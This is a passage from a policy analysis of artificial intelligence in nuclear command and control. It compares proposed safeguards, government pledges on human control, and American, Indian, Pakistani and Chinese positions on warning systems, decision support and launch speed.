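Sethi concedes that states could not check whether others had kept a promise to take these steps ("None of this can, of course, be verifiable"). Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily establish what software an adversary runs in its command bunkers, and an update could change it the next day. Sethi argues that the steps are still in each state's own interest, because no government gains from a crisis in which its adversary fears losing the ability to retaliate. They would therefore reduce risk even if a state took them alone, provided that it was somewhat open about them. Sethi would prefer bilateral or multilateral agreements but thinks they are unlikely in the present political climate.

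The reply is convincing for some safeguards. An air gap and extra human checks protect a state from its own software whether or not its adversary has them, so a government that cheated on these would mostly endanger itself. Self-interest is a weaker reason to obey the bans on cyberattacks and data manipulation, because a state would give up a potentially useful weapon that its adversary could secretly keep. The lack of verification therefore matters much more for these bans.

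Partial transparency is also difficult because other states are reassured only by what they can see, but a detailed account of a command system would help anyone planning to attack it. A government could publish its rules on AI and describe who has to approve what without revealing how the system works. Publishing the rules would not prove compliance, but it would make departing from them more awkward for officials and officers.

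### What governments have committed to

Sethi wants all nuclear-armed states to commit to human responsibility over nuclear decision-making, "including the decision support and communication systems". Most government statements cover less. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover the systems that inform that decision. Two months earlier, sixty countries at the REAIM summit in Seoul had endorsed a statement on human control where AI is used in NC3. Sethi counts only three nuclear-weapon states among them, the United States, Britain and France.

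The broadest text came a year later, when the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously. The preamble lists concerns very close to Sethi's, including distorted decision-making, less time to respond and automation bias. But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, even when worded as demands, and this one contains no technical safeguards such as an air gap.

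The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

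These votes do not show that the governments want machines to decide. France and Britain voted against the resolution, though it records that both have affirmed human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions, which is nearly the standard Sethi asks for. The United States seems to object partly to UN rules on AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States opposed another resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

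The pressure for a commitment therefore comes mostly from states without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

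After abstaining in the November committee vote, India (2025) said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its reasons for abstaining were that states do not yet share an understanding of some of the concepts, that AI could improve NC3, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India was willing to take a position on military AI, since it voted for a broader resolution on the subject in the same session, though it abstained on two paragraphs.

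Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the pledge on human decisions at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) quotes the speech and interprets India's abstention as a protest against rules that neglect nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would fit India's usual diplomacy, but India did not give this reason in its explanation of the vote.

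India has thus promised that a human will decide, but not that humans will control the systems that inform the decision. Its view that AI could improve NC3 does not rule out the uses that worry Sethi most. India's position is closer to Sethi's on alert levels, since, as Ballawar notes, it has long called for states to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert.

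## Agreement and disagreement with US and European analysts

Several American analysts share Sethi's central claim, and at least one published it before she did. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he welcomed the agreement between Biden and Xi on human control but argued that it overshadows a harder problem. In his view, AI in sensors, intelligence systems and ordinary military networks can give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events, and they may not know that AI helped shape it.

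The number of systems involved makes this hard to prevent. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional ones feed into them, so a small error in one model could grow as it passes through several others. Shanahan also worries about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An analyst might use one for a routine assessment that later reaches nuclear planners with nothing to show that AI was involved. Shanahan would make officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would usefully add to Sethi's seven safeguards, none of which would show a leader which parts of a briefing came from software. Disclosure does little to help a leader who has no time to ask questions, so Shanahan also wants militaries to map AI's influences on NC3 before a crisis.

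The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these analysts draw on much of the same research. Sethi takes a definition of AI from a 2023 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, and quotes RAND and the Livermore volume on the dangers. Other American writers cite the same reports and each other. Neither Shanahan's article nor Sethi's brief contains a real case of AI misleading a nuclear commander.

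They also differ on how far AI has already spread. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, whereas Sethi writes that it is increasingly part of nuclear systems. The answer depends largely on what counts as AI and as NC3, and governments do not agree on these terms either. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states share no definition of human control. Some may mean a human in the loop, and others a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine that acts unless the person stops it. In China, NC3 refers mainly to the software used for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore make the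 same promise about NC3 but apply it to very different systems.

Each country's own wording is also unsettled. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the United States asks for human "control" over nuclear decisions but only human "judgement" over conventional force. It is unclear which standard applies to an aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. In November 2025, China went back to promising human control over "relevant" weapon systems, without specifying nuclear ones.

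Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, has proposed more specific rules. In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, much as Sethi would. Kimball would also bar AI from devising new strikes during a war and from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, a use that Sethi's safeguards do not clearly permit or forbid. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in NC3 to a standing group of government experts. Other states could then question these reports, although the reports would not prove that a state was telling the truth.

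Sethi and Kimball differ more on deterrence itself. Kimball considers reliance on it unsustainable and wants states to move away from it, while Sethi wants to make it more stable. A defence ministry that believes in deterrence could accept all of Sethi's reasoning but only some of Kimball's.

### How far AI should enter warning and decision support

Sethi would let AI support decisions but not replace human judgement. US Strategic Command is more enthusiastic. In a March 2026 statement to Congress, quoted by Kimball, its commander said that AI and machine learning are now "integral" to its mission because they help people analyse vast streams of data. A year earlier, the previous commander had promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*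 that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI.

The best example of a benefit is Pathfinder, a system used by NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. These data used to sit in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see them all together. Operators can now assess threats faster. Without such software, an officer may have to judge a threat on only part of the evidence.

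Mishra and Reiner also note that most AI in NC3 so far has been narrow, performing a single task such as predicting equipment failure or recognising a launch. Some of it follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output and engineers can check why. Sethi treats AI as one broad category, which makes the warnings about it less precise. A rule-based launch detector can be wrong, but it poses a different problem from a language model that summarises intelligence.

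Faster analysis could leave more time for a decision. In *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) argues that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people before a president decides. AI could also reroute messages when an enemy jams or hacks communications, which would make retaliation more certain, and Sethi values that certainty most. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) similarly argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better warning and more resilient second-strike forces if militaries implement it properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* applies that condition to automation bias, exploitable software and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

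Hays and Sethi disagree most clearly about policy options. Hays would like AI to simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that are not obvious, whereas Sethi might prohibit it from generating options at all. Under a ban, people could miss a good way out of a crisis. But people can debate a list of options in peacetime, which they cannot do with one that software produces during a crisis. A compromise would be to let software suggest options in peacetime and have people decide which to keep. Sethi's reference to "pre-determined" options seems to rule that out too.

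Sethi and Hays are closer on other points. Hays places four uses of AI in the highest risk category: launching without human authorisation, making launch-on-warning decisions with opaque models, giving crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time, and detecting or countering faked signals with software that can trigger retaliation automatically. Hays rates software that sorts information in command centres as a medium risk, but accepts that it could bias decisions. Sethi would probably rate it higher, because the 2026 brief is largely about that kind of influence.

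Hays also raises a problem for systems that combine many sources. The satellites that provide most American missile warning have passed a strict certification process that tests whether they will perform exactly as intended. Newer networks mix cheaper military and commercial sensors, and some may contribute to NC3 without that certification. Adding sensors can make a warning more reliable, but only if officers know which ones to trust, and Hays leaves open how much weight data from the uncertified ones should carry.

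Exercises could settle part of the disagreement. Officers would assess simulated crises, some involving a real attack and some a false alarm, with and without AI. Researchers would count how often the officers missed a real attack or mistook a false alarm for one, and record how much time they saved with AI and how they used it. The results would favor Hays if officers with AI made fewer errors and used the extra time to consult, and Sethi if they decided sooner after considering fewer options.

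Exercises could not show that a warning system is reliable enough for nuclear use, though. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it gives a false alarm less than once in 100,000 occasions, they would need about 300,000 tests without a false alarm. The tests would also have to resemble a real nuclear attack, and nobody has recorded sensor data from one.

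### Whether speed strengthens deterrence

The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. Hays says a president facing a large nuclear attack could order a launch as soon as sensors had confirmed it, wait until the first warheads exploded, or ride out the whole attack and then retaliate. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first explosions, but other writers use it for a launch before any warhead has landed.

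One argument for an early launch is that silos cannot move, so a president who waited might lose most of the land-based missiles. Submarines are much harder to destroy, but, as Hays points out, getting orders to them during a war can be difficult. An attack might also kill the country's leaders or cut their communications.

The United States deliberately does not reveal which response it would choose. An attacker who cannot rule out an early launch cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. The option to launch early might therefore deter an attack even if no president would ever use it. For missiles in silos, this is a good reply to Sethi's view that deterrence does not depend on speed.

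But the United States does not depend on those missiles alone. If its submarines survive and can receive orders, it can wait, lose some weapons and still retaliate. Keeping the option to launch early also means Russia has to plan for it, which could make Russian leaders more hurried in a crisis. And crews could not disable a land-based missile after launching it by mistake.

Hays's position on speed is fairly close to Sethi's. He recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, so that the system keeps working after an attack destroys parts of it. Kimball goes further and wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. American analysts therefore disagree among themselves about speed and do not oppose Sethi as a group.

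Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin are at the far end of that debate. In the 2019 article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that new weapons were leaving a president too little time, and suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system to detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance. Fetter and Sankaran's later estimate of two minutes in one hypersonic attack suggests that their worry about time was reasonable. Like the Soviet Perimeter, such a system could retaliate even after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

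The main objection to an automatic response is that it would remove the last human check on a false alarm. Someone like Petrov can consider whether an attack makes sense in the circumstances, which a response chosen months earlier would not reflect. Shanahan expects AI to bring the military large benefits in other areas, but he would leave the launch decision to humans permanently.

There are other ways to protect the ability to retaliate from a surprise attack on the leadership. An American president can give orders from an aircraft, and other aircraft with long trailing antennas can relay them to submerged submarines. These arrangements have weaknesses, but spending money to strengthen them would address the problem Lowther and McGiffin raise without handing the decision to AI.

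A simple comparison shows what evidence would help. Suppose that keeping the option of an early launch lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by a, but adds b to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. If both events would be equally disastrous, the option reduces the danger only if

a > b

Nobody outside government has a good estimate of either number. Assessments of how many weapons and communication links would survive an attack would help to estimate a, as would Russian records showing how much planners worry about an early American launch. The best evidence for b would be a full history of false alarms and how far each one got towards a decision. If AI made false alarms rarer, b would fall, and governments would find it easier to justify keeping the option that Sethi wants them to renounce.

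### Whether the arguments fit India, Pakistan and China

Most of the American research concerns two countries with thousands of warheads each and forces that can launch within minutes. Sethi's 2026 brief does not examine South Asia separately, but Sethi (2024) does in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*. Sethi describes India and Pakistan as having modest arsenals and robust command systems, and stresses that their rivalry also involves China. India distrusts China because of its behaviour along their disputed border, while Pakistan sees it as a friend that has supplied nuclear and missile technology.

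Akhtar, a Pakistani analyst, and Sethi, an Indian one, jointly link emerging technologies to an arms race between several pairs of rivals in the region. Kimball (2025), in *Pakistan and the Nuclear Danger in Asia*, likewise describes a three-way race. A surveillance system that India acquires to watch China could also alarm Pakistan. A two-country agreement on the Cold War model might therefore leave out China, which prompted the purchase.

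This is also a problem for a more optimistic American argument. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, expects new technology to reinforce stability if the United States, its allies and its partners have it. Even if that is right globally, it does little to reassure Pakistan if India gets the technology, or India if Pakistan gets it from China.

The most obvious difference between the India-Pakistan and US-Russia cases is distance. Major Indian and Pakistani cities and military formations are close together, so leaders may have very little time to work out whether a missile is nuclear, conventional or accidental. ThePrint, an Indian news site, warns against treating this as unique. Europe also had nuclear missiles based nearby during the Cold War, so some American and European experience may apply.

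Short distances weaken one reassuring American finding, that mobile launchers can drive away before long-range missiles arrive. The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time it has to move. If a missile takes 10 minutes to arrive instead of 30, that area is one-ninth as large, provided the launcher can drive in any direction. An attack that would have needed 36 warheads would then need about four. The attacker would still have to find the launcher first, and AI might help with that. Sethi's fear for retaliatory forces may therefore be more justified in South Asia than in the cases the American studies examined.

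India, Pakistan and China have traditionally not kept their nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, so a false warning is less likely to lead straight to a nuclear strike. The danger is more likely to come from the fighting that comes before one. *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), argues that AI does not yet run launch systems in the region but is entering conventional forces. There, AI could speed up weapons, shorten the time for decisions, make it easier to deny an attack and lead one side to think it has a strategic advantage.

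India's official plans for military AI are mostly about conventional fighting and border security. As Saalman notes, a 2022 government report on defence uses of AI does not contain the word "nuclear". There are some signs of AI being used closer to the nuclear forces, including in the manufacture of Agni and Prithvi missiles, but better manufacturing has little direct effect on a leader's judgement. AI used in surveillance matters more to that judgement. South Asian Voices (2026) warns that surveillance and reconnaissance in both countries could lead to cognitive overload, when people receive more information than they can interpret.

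Pakistan is at an earlier stage, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia*. Pakistan has set up military centres for AI and emerging technologies, works with a Chinese company on uncrewed aircraft and has bought Chinese drones for reconnaissance and strikes.

Under the arrangements India published in 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council chaired by the national security adviser provides information for that decision and carries it out. AI could shape much of the information the Executive Council presents even if India keeps its promise that humans will decide. This part of Sethi's argument applies to India quite well because it does not depend on American weapons or alert levels.

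China is a less clear case. Saalman reports that its November 2025 white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is building. According to an American study she cites, Chinese nuclear orders are likely to go directly from the top military leadership to launch units, which would make a quick launch easier. If China links better warning to missiles that it keeps ready, the American debate about false alarms will become much more relevant to it. Missing a real attack is also dangerous, and Su and colleagues point out that states may adopt more AI because they fear doing so.

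Chinese analysts have made arguments similar to Sethi's for some time. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, argued that AI could destabilise deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if AI could not prevent retaliation. It also argued that AI could help where rivals distrust each other, because better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information. That argument deserves attention in South Asia, where India and Pakistan have had little regular dialogue on nuclear risks in recent years. But surveillance that reassures one side's leaders can alarm the other's. APLN argues that the two countries could reduce the risks from AI without a broad arms control agreement, which is more realistic than waiting for one.

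The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan could provide better evidence than another comparison with the Cold War. Researchers would need to know which AI tools each side used, how quickly information reached political leaders, and whether either country raised the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Signs that software influenced how one side interpreted the other's actions, or that nuclear forces moved within hours, would support applying the American warnings to the region. If the weapons stayed at low readiness and leaders had days to consult, conventional escalation would deserve more attention than missile warning. For China, the most useful evidence would be whether it has begun to keep missiles ready to launch when its new warning systems report an attack.
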